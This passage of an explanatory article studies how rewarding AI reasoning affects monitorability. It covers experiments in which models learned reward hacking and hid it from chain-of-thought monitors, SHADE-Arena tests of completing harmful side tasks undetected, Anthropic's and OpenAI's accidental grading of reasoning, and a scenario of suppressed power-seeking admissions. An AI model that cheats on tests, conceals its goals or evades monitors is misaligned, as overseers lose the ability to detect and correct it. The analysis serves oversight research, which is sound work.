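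On coding, the monitor's accuracy stayed at 92% until its reward was added. But nearly 96% of the attempts involved cheating, so a monitor that flagged every attempt would have been more accurate. The monitor was also instructed to count reasoning without a detailed general solution as cheating, and the reasoning in these runs scored only 0.8 out of 4 on Emmons and colleagues' coverage scale. The monitor may have flagged attempts more for thin reasoning than for admissions of cheating.

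Undetected cheating increased on all three tasks, as the earlier calculation with three kinds of attempt predicted. That calculation also predicted less cheating in total, but total cheating fell only on coding. It barely changed on maths and rose from 85% to 98% on formalisation. One possible reason for the rise is that the monitor often penalised honest formalisations. It misjudged 21% of the attempts by models trained on the true reward, and only 7% of those models' attempts cheated, so at least 14% of the attempts were honest but flagged as cheating. The calculation assumed that the process grader always gives honest work full marks. If it doesn't, hidden shortcuts have a further advantage.

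Meanwhile, the monitor's reward made the reasoning look better. The reasoning's coverage score rose from 0.8 to 1.7 on coding and from 2.1 to 3.3 on maths, and its legibility score stayed close to the maximum of 4. A developer who checked only those scores would have thought the extra reward was an improvement. This is very close to Kokotajlo's worry that process feedback trains reasoning to look nice.

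On coding tasks, the models trained with the monitor's reward cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 steps and then went back to cheating, so a short trial could also have misled a developer into thinking the reward worked.

The pattern appeared in several models. When the researchers repeated the formalisation comparison with Gemma-4-12B, monitor accuracy fell from 73% early in training to 17% with the task reward alone, and from 68% to 2% when they added the monitor's reward. Three other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave similar results on coding.

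### What made the damage larger or smaller

The calculation implied that harm depends on how far the two rewards conflict. Cheating gains the most reward where honest work usually fails. Models trained on the true reward succeeded on 78% of coding attempts, but on only 34% of formalisation attempts and 24% of maths attempts. Under mixed feedback, the final cheating rate was 72% on coding and 97–98% on the other two tasks. Three tasks that differ in many ways can't establish a trend, but the results are in the expected direction.

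Harm should also depend on how well the grader recognises a hidden shortcut. The Qualcomm researchers replaced the maths monitor with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which at first wrongly flagged 53% of honest attempts. They rewrote its instructions to describe the flaw in the task reward and list ordinary mathematical techniques it should accept, and the rate fell to 13%. In two of three training runs that used this monitor with mixed feedback, cheating stayed low and the models solved about as many problems as those trained on the true reward. In the third, cheating rose to nearly all attempts and monitor accuracy collapsed.

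Mixed feedback can help when the monitor is well informed, but the same set-up can also fail badly. Even when it helps, a developer who knows the flaw in the task reward well enough to describe it to a monitor could probably fix the reward instead.

The remaining condition was that the model can reach the answer without informative reasoning. The Qualcomm researchers tested this with simple equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044. The extra reward was deliberately perverse, since the model earned it when the monitor read the reasoning and predicted a wrong answer. A model with 3 billion parameters, which needed written working for these problems, learned to write reasoning that the monitor nearly always rejected. But its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%, and its average output shrank from about 150 tokens to about 100.

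A 7-billion-parameter model satisfied both rewards. This fits the inequality for when concealment spreads, because the small model lost outcome reward by making its reasoning less informative, and the larger one stood to lose much less. If this pattern continues as models grow, needing to write out the working will protect monitorability less in larger models. But this is one comparison, within one family of small models, on problems that are trivial for modern systems.

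### Less faithful, or only harder to monitor?

Monitor accuracy is a measure of monitorability. The study's nearest approach to a measure of faithfulness is its estimate of mutual information. For each answer y, the researchers compare its probability after the reasoning c that led to it with its average probability after the reasoning in all 16 attempts at the same question:

$\hat I = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} \pi(y \mid x, c_k)$

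If the answer is equally likely after any reasoning, the estimate is zero. If the answer's probability is 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the estimate is log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers divide the estimate by the length of the answer, so the reported values are much smaller. Like the tests that alter a model's reasoning, this one measures whether the reasoning affects the answer.

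On coding, the estimated connection between the reasoning and the program was 0.015 after training on the true reward, 0.002 after training on the flawed task reward, and 0.004 after training on the flawed task reward plus the monitor's reward. The flawed task reward had already removed most of the connection, and adding the monitor's reward did not weaken it further. Yet monitor accuracy fell from 92% to 28%. On formalisation, the estimate was 0.019 with the task reward alone and 0.023 with both rewards.

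The monitor's reward lowered the final estimate of mutual information only on maths, from −0.12 to −0.16. True mutual information can't be negative, so these figures are rough. The researchers write that the connection deteriorated further on all three tasks, but their final averages don't support that.

The experiment therefore supports Kokotajlo's claim more strongly for monitorability than for faithfulness. On coding, the reasoning had little effect on the program under either scheme, but the schemes differed in whether the monitor accepted the reasoning. This is consistent with the earlier formula, in which a process reward makes clean reasoning more common without changing what the model does after writing it.

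The paper also explains mathematically why the two properties can come apart. Let a be whether the model cheated, which someone could work out from the question and the answer. Then

$I(y; c \mid x) = I(a; c \mid x) + I(y; c \mid a, x)$

The left side is how much the reasoning reveals about the answer. Part of that is information about whether the model cheated, and the rest concerns everything else in the answer. Reading the reasoning can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most

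$\sqrt{2\,I(a; c \mid x)}$

compared with reading the question alone. If the reasoning carries 0.02 units of information about cheating, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Reasoning that has no connection with the answer can't help a monitor at all. But reasoning can have a strong effect on the answer and still reveal nothing about cheating, much as the medical diagnoses left out the influence of the patient's sex.

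The percentages are probably poor forecasts for larger systems, partly because the researchers encouraged the models to cheat. They trained the models on examples of cheating programs before the coding runs, and stated in the maths prompt that negative answers would earn higher rewards. Every set of models got the same encouragement, so the comparison between rewards is still fair, but cheating probably appeared sooner than it would have without it. The researchers also put heavy pressure on the reasoning. In the coding runs, passing the visible tests earned one point, while reasoning that the monitor approved earned two points more than reasoning it flagged.

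The experiment used the same monitor to reward the reasoning and to measure how much less cheating could be detected afterward, so some of the loss may be specific to that monitor. A stronger monitor, or one the model hadn't trained against, might have caught more of the cheating. A frontier developer would have better monitors, but its models could also do more without writing it down. The experiment shows that mixed feedback can cause the predicted harm, but not how much harm a developer should expect from a small process reward on ordinary tasks.

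### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Developers may also train a model's reasoning for purposes unrelated to cheating, such as making it shorter, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried three ways of training for brevity on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, using 2,223 competition maths problems.

ThinkPrune cuts off each attempt at a fixed length before grading it, so an attempt that has not reached an answer by then gets no reward. This is outcome-based feedback with a length limit, since attempts within the limit get no extra reward for being shorter. L1 puts a target number of tokens in the prompt and reduces the reward if the output is longer or shorter than the target. The researchers tested targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

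The group length penalty, or GLP, compares attempts at the same question. An attempt of length n gets a length score of

$0.5 - \dfrac{n - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$

where the minimum and maximum are the shortest and longest attempts in the group. A correct attempt therefore gains up to 0.5 for being short and loses up to 0.5 for being long, before the developer applies a weight. A wrong attempt can lose reward for its length but never gain any.

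To measure faithfulness, the researchers used counterfactual simulatability, with three other language models as the predictors. The seven tasks included predicting whether a patient has diabetes and whether an employee will leave. If $a_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the reasoning and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

$(a_1 - a_0)/(1 - a_0)$

which is the share of the original errors that the reasoning removes. For Olmo before training, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 77.9%, a score of 38.4%. The results were:

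| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| GLP | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained settings, but shorter reasoning wasn't the main cause. GLP cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, to around 350 tokens, and its score rose. Olmo with the 3,000-token target wrote nearly three times as much and lost 18 points.

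The losses mostly coincided with falls in consistency, which the researchers measured by asking each model the same question ten times and counting how often it gave its most common answer. Changes in consistency had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in the faithfulness score, compared with 0.46 for changes in length. If a model gives different answers to the same question, nobody can reliably predict them, however good its reasoning is.

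Before L1 training, Olmo predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for 1% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it predicted diabetes for 91% of patients with glucose in the diabetic range, about half of those in the prediabetic range, and a quarter of those in the normal range. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor, and its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. In other cases, training made the models more consistent. For example, L1 raised Qwen3-4B's faithfulness score by around 20 points on a task about bank marketing.

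Some of the loss came from the text of the reasoning. When the small difference between two questions changed the model's answer, a reader most needs to know what the answer depended on. In those cases, the starting models' reasoning already made the predictors 2–3 points less accurate. After training, the reasoning lowered their accuracy by a further 3–8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted hints and measured monitorability with the score Yan and Hewitt used for individual hacks, where 1 is perfect. In one test, the model saw something that revealed a user's views before helping that user with a decision. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its starting model, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter.

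The other test added a remark to a medical question, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a wrong answer. Monitorability scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models. But with the 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The monitor classified Qwen3-8B's reasoning as ignoring the remark in 40% of responses, up from 6% before training. The drop in scores depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. Some of the models also became easier to sway with these remarks, which monitorability scores don't measure.

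These results are milder than those of the monitor-reward experiment, which fits the conditions for harm. In the earlier coding example, a length penalty reduced disclosure because the model could cheat during training and save tokens by not admitting it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained on maths problems without planting any shortcut and tested the models on hints in other tasks, so training never directly rewarded a model for using a hint and leaving it out. The study shows that training models to be brief in general did little damage to disclosure unless the compression was severe, but it didn't test what happens when training rewards brevity at the expense of disclosure. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite one earlier study in which a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, and report that Kaufmann and colleagues found a reduction in toy tasks.

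The study also lacks a control needed to test Kokotajlo's claim, a model trained on the same problems for correctness alone. It compares each trained model with its starting model, so some of the lost consistency might come from the extra maths training rather than the length pressure. This possibility is worth checking because Olmo showed a large loss of consistency even with the generous 3,000-token target. The study also doesn't cover agents that carry out long tasks, because even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete the tasks reliably enough to evaluate.

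### Rewarding a single language

Another reward on the form of the reasoning is for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and for using a simple format to separate the reasoning from the answer. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.

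The reward puts a rough limit on how much accuracy the model should give up to stay in the right language. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and 10% of the words in an attempt are in the wrong language. Replacing those words adds 0.1 points, so it raises the expected reward if it lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than 10 percentage points.

DeepSeek tested the effect of the language-consistency reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages in its reasoning as training went on, while with it the language stayed stable. Maths scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek used the reward anyway because people prefer readable reasoning.

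The full-size model's scores don't show how much accuracy was lost by rewarding the reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on the AIME maths contest fell from 77.9% for R1-Zero to 59.0% for the first intermediate version of R1, then recovered to 79.8% in the finished model. They attribute the fall to the small set of example reasoning used at the start, and several other things also changed between stages.

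Rewarding a model for reasoning in one language could plausibly lower its accuracy, because mixing languages can help. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces English–Chinese mixing mainly to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and finds that forcing a model to use one language significantly lowers its accuracy on maths problems. Accuracy can also fall when developers control the language through the prompt. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes earlier work in which this made reasoning easier to audit but less accurate, especially in languages with little training data. In *LANG* (2026), prompting raised one small model's language consistency on a maths test from 23.3% to 85.1%, but its accuracy dropped by 11.3%. The paper's own training method, which combines a language reward with hints in several languages, largely avoided this trade-off.

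*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines a simple reward for reasoning in a target language, in which a language detector passes or fails each response. When models also earned a reward from a stronger model that judged their reasoning, they often passed the detector while still writing many Chinese and English words instead of reasoning properly in the target language.

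A language reward clearly makes reasoning more legible, but none of these experiments tests whether it also makes reasoning less faithful. There is little reason to expect the reward to directly teach a model to hide shortcuts, since an admission like "I will return the expected outputs" earns the same language score as an innocent English sentence of the same length. However, a model that relies on mixed-language notes could lose some of its useful reasoning.

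DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the content of its reasoning. In the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it trained the model on general requests as well as reasoning problems. The reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The reward model for harmlessness, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored the reasoning and the summary together. DeepSeek thus deliberately used the kind of mixed feedback Kokotajlo warned about in a model it released. It tested the effect of the language reward by training without it, but reported no similar test of the harmlessness reward.

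## What did accidental mixing at Anthropic and OpenAI show?

DeepSeek chose to let a reward model read R1's reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI now try to avoid this, but both have discovered that graders had access to the reasoning during the training of models they later released.

Developers can easily give graders access to a model's reasoning by accident. A reinforcement learning run consists of episodes, also called trajectories, each of which is one full attempt at a task. After each episode, the training system passes a record of the attempt to the reward code. Suppose a model is filling in a spreadsheet and writes in its reasoning, "row 12 looks wrong, but I'll leave it". If the record includes the reasoning, a preference model may lower the score because of that remark. The developer intended to reward only the outcome, but the feedback now depends on the reasoning too. If a program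 receives the same record but checks only a total in the spreadsheet, the reasoning doesn't affect the score. The share of episodes in which graders had access to the reasoning is therefore an upper limit on the share in which it affected the reward.

### Three disclosures from Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage. It asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for reasoning about deception or reward hacking. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible.

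In its revised risk report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. The company had no strict policy against such pressure, and internal miscommunications about it surfaced only because METR asked questions. It had moved away from the practice with newer models. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a note to its Claude Opus 4.5 documentation saying that it was still not training on the chain of thought.

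The admission affects how to read Anthropic's earlier hint tests, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time. Rewarding the reasoning during training may have caused some of those omissions, so the figure doesn't show how often a model rewarded only for its answers would mention hints.

It also weakened part of Anthropic's safety case. Anthropic had argued that a model with a dangerous goal would need to work out in writing how to hide it, and that people would notice. METR replied that reinforcement learning could simply teach a model not to write about such goals, so the model would not need to plan how to hide them. Anthropic had also observed that reward hacks detected in the code and mentions of them in the reasoning had declined at the same rate. It expected mentions to fall faster if the model were learning to conceal its hacks. METR was not convinced,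 because neither count would include a hack that went undetected in both places. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reported that a technical error had let the reasoning affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. The episodes were concentrated late in training, when less training remained to undo what the model learned.

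Two months later, in a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a much larger error. In about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes, the reward code had access to the chain of thought, and in some cases a preference model read it. The error was confined to graphical interface tasks, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. If about 8% of Opus 4.6's episodes were affected too, the error Anthropic reported in February accounted for at most roughly one eight-hundredth of that model's exposure. Anthropic did not know whether the larger error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have improved the model's ability to keep secrets.

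### What the Claude models left out

Anthropic tests secret-keeping with SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without being detected by a weaker model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, significantly more than earlier models. With reasoning turned off, however, it succeeded in 16% of attempts, compared with 26% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 therefore revealed less in its reasoning but was not stealthier in general.

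The accidental grading could have contributed to the drop, but so could many other changes between the two models. The system card suggests that both models may leave out side tasks because they trained on reasoning written by earlier models, and because they sometimes write reasoning-like text in their answers, which training does grade. Both explanations also apply to Opus 4.5, so they explain the drop only if their effects were stronger in Opus 4.6. Nobody can say how much the accidental grading contributed without a copy of Opus 4.6 trained without it.

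Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, criticised Anthropic's handling of all three cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A commenter wondered whether control over the reasoning would differ between the kinds of task affected by the larger error and other kinds, such as software engineering. That comparison could partly make up for the missing copy. As an invented example, if disclosure fell by 30 percentage points on office tasks between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 but by only 10 on software tasks, the extra 20 points would be evidence that the error mattered. Equal falls would be harder to interpret, because a habit learned on office tasks might spread to software.

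Anthropic did find evidence against one form of unfaithfulness, a code hidden in the wording. It retrained one version of the Opus 4.6 base model on 11,000 maths transcripts with their original reasoning, and another on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased by a different model. Paraphrasing should have erased most such codes, but the two versions scored about the same on a maths contest, so the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text. The test can't detect omissions, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

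Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training. He thought the accidental grading mattered less than the fact that the models do not strongly distinguish their reasoning from their answers, which lets rewards for answers also shape the reasoning.

### OpenAI's disclosure

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed errors of its own in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. Redwood's post had earlier praised the company for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning free of this pressure. A new automated system had found that graders scored the chain of thought in some of the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The error did not reach GPT-5.5. OpenAI already had a policy against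 grading its reasoning models' chains of thought, and kept it. The company found "no clear reductions" in monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI had shown a draft to Redwood, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The graders were language models that scored transcripts, and these scores fed into the reward. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

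OpenAI first checked whether access to the reasoning had changed the graders' scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. This rules out a large effect but not a small one. Redwood pointed out that if the two graders without access disagreed 3% of the time because of their prompts, the comparison could miss a 1% effect from the reasoning. As a more informative measure, it suggested dividing the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning by the standard deviation of rewards during training, which would show how much of the variation in reward came from the reasoning.

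OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score over the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### What the monitorability score measures

The score comes from OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*. A second model, the monitor, reads the task and the chain of thought but not the final answer, and tries to identify something about the first model's behaviour. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes the three kinds of test. Intervention tests add an outside influence, such as a hint, and check whether the reasoning reflects its effect. Process tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task. Outcome-property tests check whether the reasoning predicts some property of the response.

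*Monitorability as a Free Gift* gives the basic formula:

$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of the cases with the property and 20% of those without it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Random guessing scores at most 0.25, when the monitor flags half of the cases.

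The score for intervention tests has the same form as the one Yan and Hewitt used for individual hacks, with separate specificity terms for responses with and without the intervention. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the aim is to detect outcomes that would not have occurred without the intervention. A case doesn't count if the hint affects the reasoning but not the outcome.

The developers of a model called Beam used the public version of these tests, as described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The model answers each prompt 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. The developers use one set of responses to identify problems that show an effect and a separate set to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour problems where the effect looked large by chance. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets,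 the scoring code and a similar filtering method in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

A steady score is good evidence that a monitor can still detect the properties tested. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, which needs evidence of its own, as *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues.

### Redwood's counter-scenario

Redwood had no major objection to the score and mostly agreed with OpenAI. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused about deploying these models. For example, if the news alone would have raised a risk estimate by 10 points, the evidence would reduce that increase to 2. The 80% figure is a personal judgement, and it doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the training did no harm.

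The review describes how both of OpenAI's checks could have missed harm. Suppose the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants power for itself in 0.1% of the affected trajectories. The grader lowers the reward in those trajectories and ignores the reasoning in all the others. During training, the model learns to stop mentioning the goal but still has it, and the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

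The grader comparison would not detect this because the scores would differ in only one affected trajectory in a thousand. The monitorability score would not detect it because its tests measure other things. Even if the tests included such admissions, the score would barely change. For example, a monitor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 has a score of 0.72. If the model stops making an admission that accounted for 0.1% of the cases to be detected, sensitivity falls to 0.799 and the score to 0.719. With 10,000 cases to detect, the standard error of the sensitivity would be 0.004, four times the drop.

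OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. If researchers or automated monitors read enough of the trajectories, they would probably notice a model announcing power-seeking goals once in a thousand attempts, though they might overlook something less blatant. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed mentions of such goals or other worrying things at perhaps 3%.

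Redwood expects that the model's reasoning in this scenario would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, so a monitor that blocks harmful actions would work about as well as before. But developers would lose the early evidence that the model had a bad goal. They might then miss harm that the model can do without reasoning about it, or train later models on that model's outputs. Kokotajlo's comment was about the same kind of loss, since he wanted to be able to read a model's troubling thoughts.

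The review also considers a grader that mostly ignores the reasoning but lets it change the score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. Redwood expects that the monitorability score would probably reveal any dangerous damage this caused. A broad decline should therefore be easier to detect than narrow, rare harm.

### How much training is 1.5%?

A small share of the training for a frontier model can still be a lot of training. Redwood supposes that the run involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them were in affected trajectories, graders had access to the reasoning in trajectories totalling 150 billion tokens. If the reasoning then changed the score in 1% of those trajectories, it affected the reward for

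$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.01 = 1.5 \times 10^9$

tokens. Redwood thinks this could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability, and on a more capable model. The actual size of the run is a commercial secret.

The review multiplies 1.5% by the 0.1% in the power-seeking scenario and gets 1.5 in 10,000, but the product is 1.5 in 100,000. The larger figure matches the calculation above, which uses 1%. With the correct figure, the affected reward in the power-seeking scenario would cover about 150 million tokens. That is still a lot of text, but the comparison with published experiments is less one-sided.

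Whether such weak pressure adds up depends on how its effect grows with the length of training, and the reviewer assumes it grows in proportion. If the reasoning causes a ten-thousandth of the usual variation in reward, training on N trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 trajectories in which nothing else affected the reward. Proportional growth follows from the update rule given earlier, as long as the algorithm is simple and each step is small. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against the assumption but thought teams inside the companies probably knew more.

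There are reasons to expect a smaller effect on rare admissions. In the simplest case, a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of an admission. If p is the probability of an admission and Δr is the reward it loses, each update lowers the log-odds by an amount proportional to

$p(1-p)\,\Delta r$

The pressure is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5, because the model rarely makes the admission and so training can rarely penalise it. A real model can also learn from penalties for similar remarks, so the pressure on a rare admission could be stronger than this estimate.

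A KL penalty would also limit the effect, however long training lasted. Suppose the model makes the admission equally often in every kind of task, and graders deduct a full point for it in 1.5% of episodes. The average penalty is then 0.015 points. In the formula for the end of training, this penalty multiplies the odds of an admission by $e^{-0.015/\beta}$. Admissions become only 3% rarer with β = 0.5, as in the coding example, but 95% rarer with β = 0.005. If the model can tell which tasks have the faulty grader, it may stop making admissions on those tasks and continue elsewhere.

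OpenAI answered the concern about scale with experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one of them involved more affected samples than any of the released models had. Redwood found this compelling for the properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and for those properties it largely answers the objection that published experiments are too small. But training may affect other properties at different speeds, and Redwood wanted OpenAI to repeat the experiments with something closer to rare admissions of bad intentions. That would require a model that already makes such admissions. If they appear in one attempt in a thousand, 100,000 samples contain only about 100.

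Redwood's conclusion also depends on how much one trusts OpenAI. The company edited its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, but some of its reassurances still rest on evidence it did not share. According to the review, someone who assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to reassure readers would find the post "absolutely not convincing".

These incidents are therefore weak evidence about Kokotajlo's claim in either direction. OpenAI's results suggest that a little accidental mixing doesn't necessarily cause a large, general loss of monitorability. This fits the earlier finding that the damage depends on how strongly the two rewards conflict. The results don't show that more mixing would be safe, and OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would reduce monitorability.

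Other causes may matter more than the accidents. Redwood mentions training on earlier models' outputs and the spread of habits from graded answers into ungraded reasoning, and warns against focusing too much on preventing direct grading. Monitorability has since declined in some models with no reported error of this kind. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning remained legible and informative. They also cite media reports, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed, that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design that lets it reason more without writing it down.

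### Catching the mistake

The incidents are much clearer evidence about company procedure. Anthropic's larger error affected several models before anyone noticed it, and OpenAI's error affected models in several releases despite a policy against grading the reasoning. A developer unaware of such an error may tell outsiders that training put negligible pressure on the reasoning and later have to revise that answer, as Anthropic did with METR.

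Redwood proposed a simple check, which is to take 100 random episodes and look at exactly what the reward code received. The chance of finding at least one affected episode in n samples is $1-(1-s)^n$, where s is the share affected. For the reported errors, this gives:

| Error | Share of episodes | Chance of finding it in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | over 99.9% | 36 |
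| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, smaller error | under 0.01% | under 1% | over 29,000 |

The person checking also has to know that the reasoning should not be there, which may not have been clear at Anthropic. A random sample would probably have missed the smaller Opus 4.6 error. Redwood suggests auditing influential parts of training, such as the end, more closely. Sampling separately from each task environment would also help, because faulty environments that supply few episodes would then be as easy to find as common ones.

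Another check from Redwood can run automatically. The developer takes a finished episode, changes only the chain of thought, and computes the reward again. The reward should not change, because the answer and the actions are the same. Some graders' scores vary slightly between runs, so the developer should also score the unchanged episode several times and look for a difference larger than this normal variation.

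A neutral rewording of the reasoning might not change the score of a grader that reacts only to admissions of cheating, so the developer should also insert an admission such as "I will return the expected outputs" and see whether the score falls. Even then, the grader might react to something the developer did not think to insert. Inspecting the grader's inputs avoids this problem because it shows whether the grader has access to the reasoning, even if no test edit changes the score.

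Redwood guessed that someone could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work, and that in a couple of weeks one person could have built a fairly reliable way to catch faulty environments before training. These are an outsider's estimates, and Redwood called its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation. It also noted that Anthropic did not rely much on monitorability in its risk reports and probably took more care with safeguards it considered central. Redwood worried more broadly that these mistakes become more likely and more dangerous as companies hand more of the development work to AI systems.

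After its own disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it was improving real-time detection of graded reasoning, safeguards against accidental grading, stress tests of monitorability, and the internal checks that catch these problems before release. Outsiders can't easily verify such measures. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat their audit of developers' monitorability disclosures with access to more than the published documents. METR's review of Opus 4 shows both the value and the limits of such access. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its checklist, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

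## Can a careful starting point protect the reasoning?

The result of training depends on the rewards and on how common each kind of attempt was at the start, which developers can influence. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, gives it the habit of reasoning in ordinary language, and a warm start on example reasoning can strengthen or change that habit. Developers also choose how strongly the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, and whether to give process and outcome feedback together or one after the other.

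### Making hidden shortcuts rare

Suppose careful preparation cuts the hidden shortcuts in the coding example from 10% of attempts to 0.1%, leaves the disclosed ones at 30%, and makes the other 69.9% honest. The rewards stay the same, with λ = 1. Under both rewards together, the formula gives:

| KL penalty | Intended method | Disclosed shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Share of shortcuts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
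| Starting model | 69.9% | 30.0% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 86.1% | 13.6% | 0.3% | 98% |
| β = 0.25 | 93.6% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 85% |
| β = 0.125 | 92.1% | 0.7% | 7.2% | 9% |
| β = 0.0625 | 19.0% | under 0.01% | 81.0% | under 0.01% |

At β = 0.5 the original start left only 29% of shortcuts disclosed, so the improvement is large. But it disappears as the penalty gets weaker. The model starts with 300 disclosed shortcuts for every hidden one, and training divides that ratio by exp(λ/β). The two kinds become equally common when

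$e^{\lambda/\beta} = 300, \qquad \lambda/\beta = \ln 300 \approx 5.7$

With λ = 1, that happens at β ≈ 0.175. From the original ratio of three to one, it happens at λ/β = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Making hidden shortcuts 100 times rarer therefore adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the value of λ/β at which most shortcuts become hidden. Making them another 100 times rarer would add only another 4.6, because this threshold grows with the logarithm of the starting odds.

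While the protection lasts, mixed feedback looks much better than it did from the original start. At β = 0.5, this model would take shortcuts in 54% of attempts under outcome reward alone, compared with 14% under both rewards. A monitor would have to block more than 99.6% of the disclosed shortcuts for outcome reward alone to let fewer through than both rewards do. From the original start, that threshold was about 69%. At β = 0.125 it is still 93%, but a developer who reads the reasoning will find a shortcut in fewer than 1% of attempts, while the model hides a shortcut in 7% of attempts.

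### How long the protection lasts

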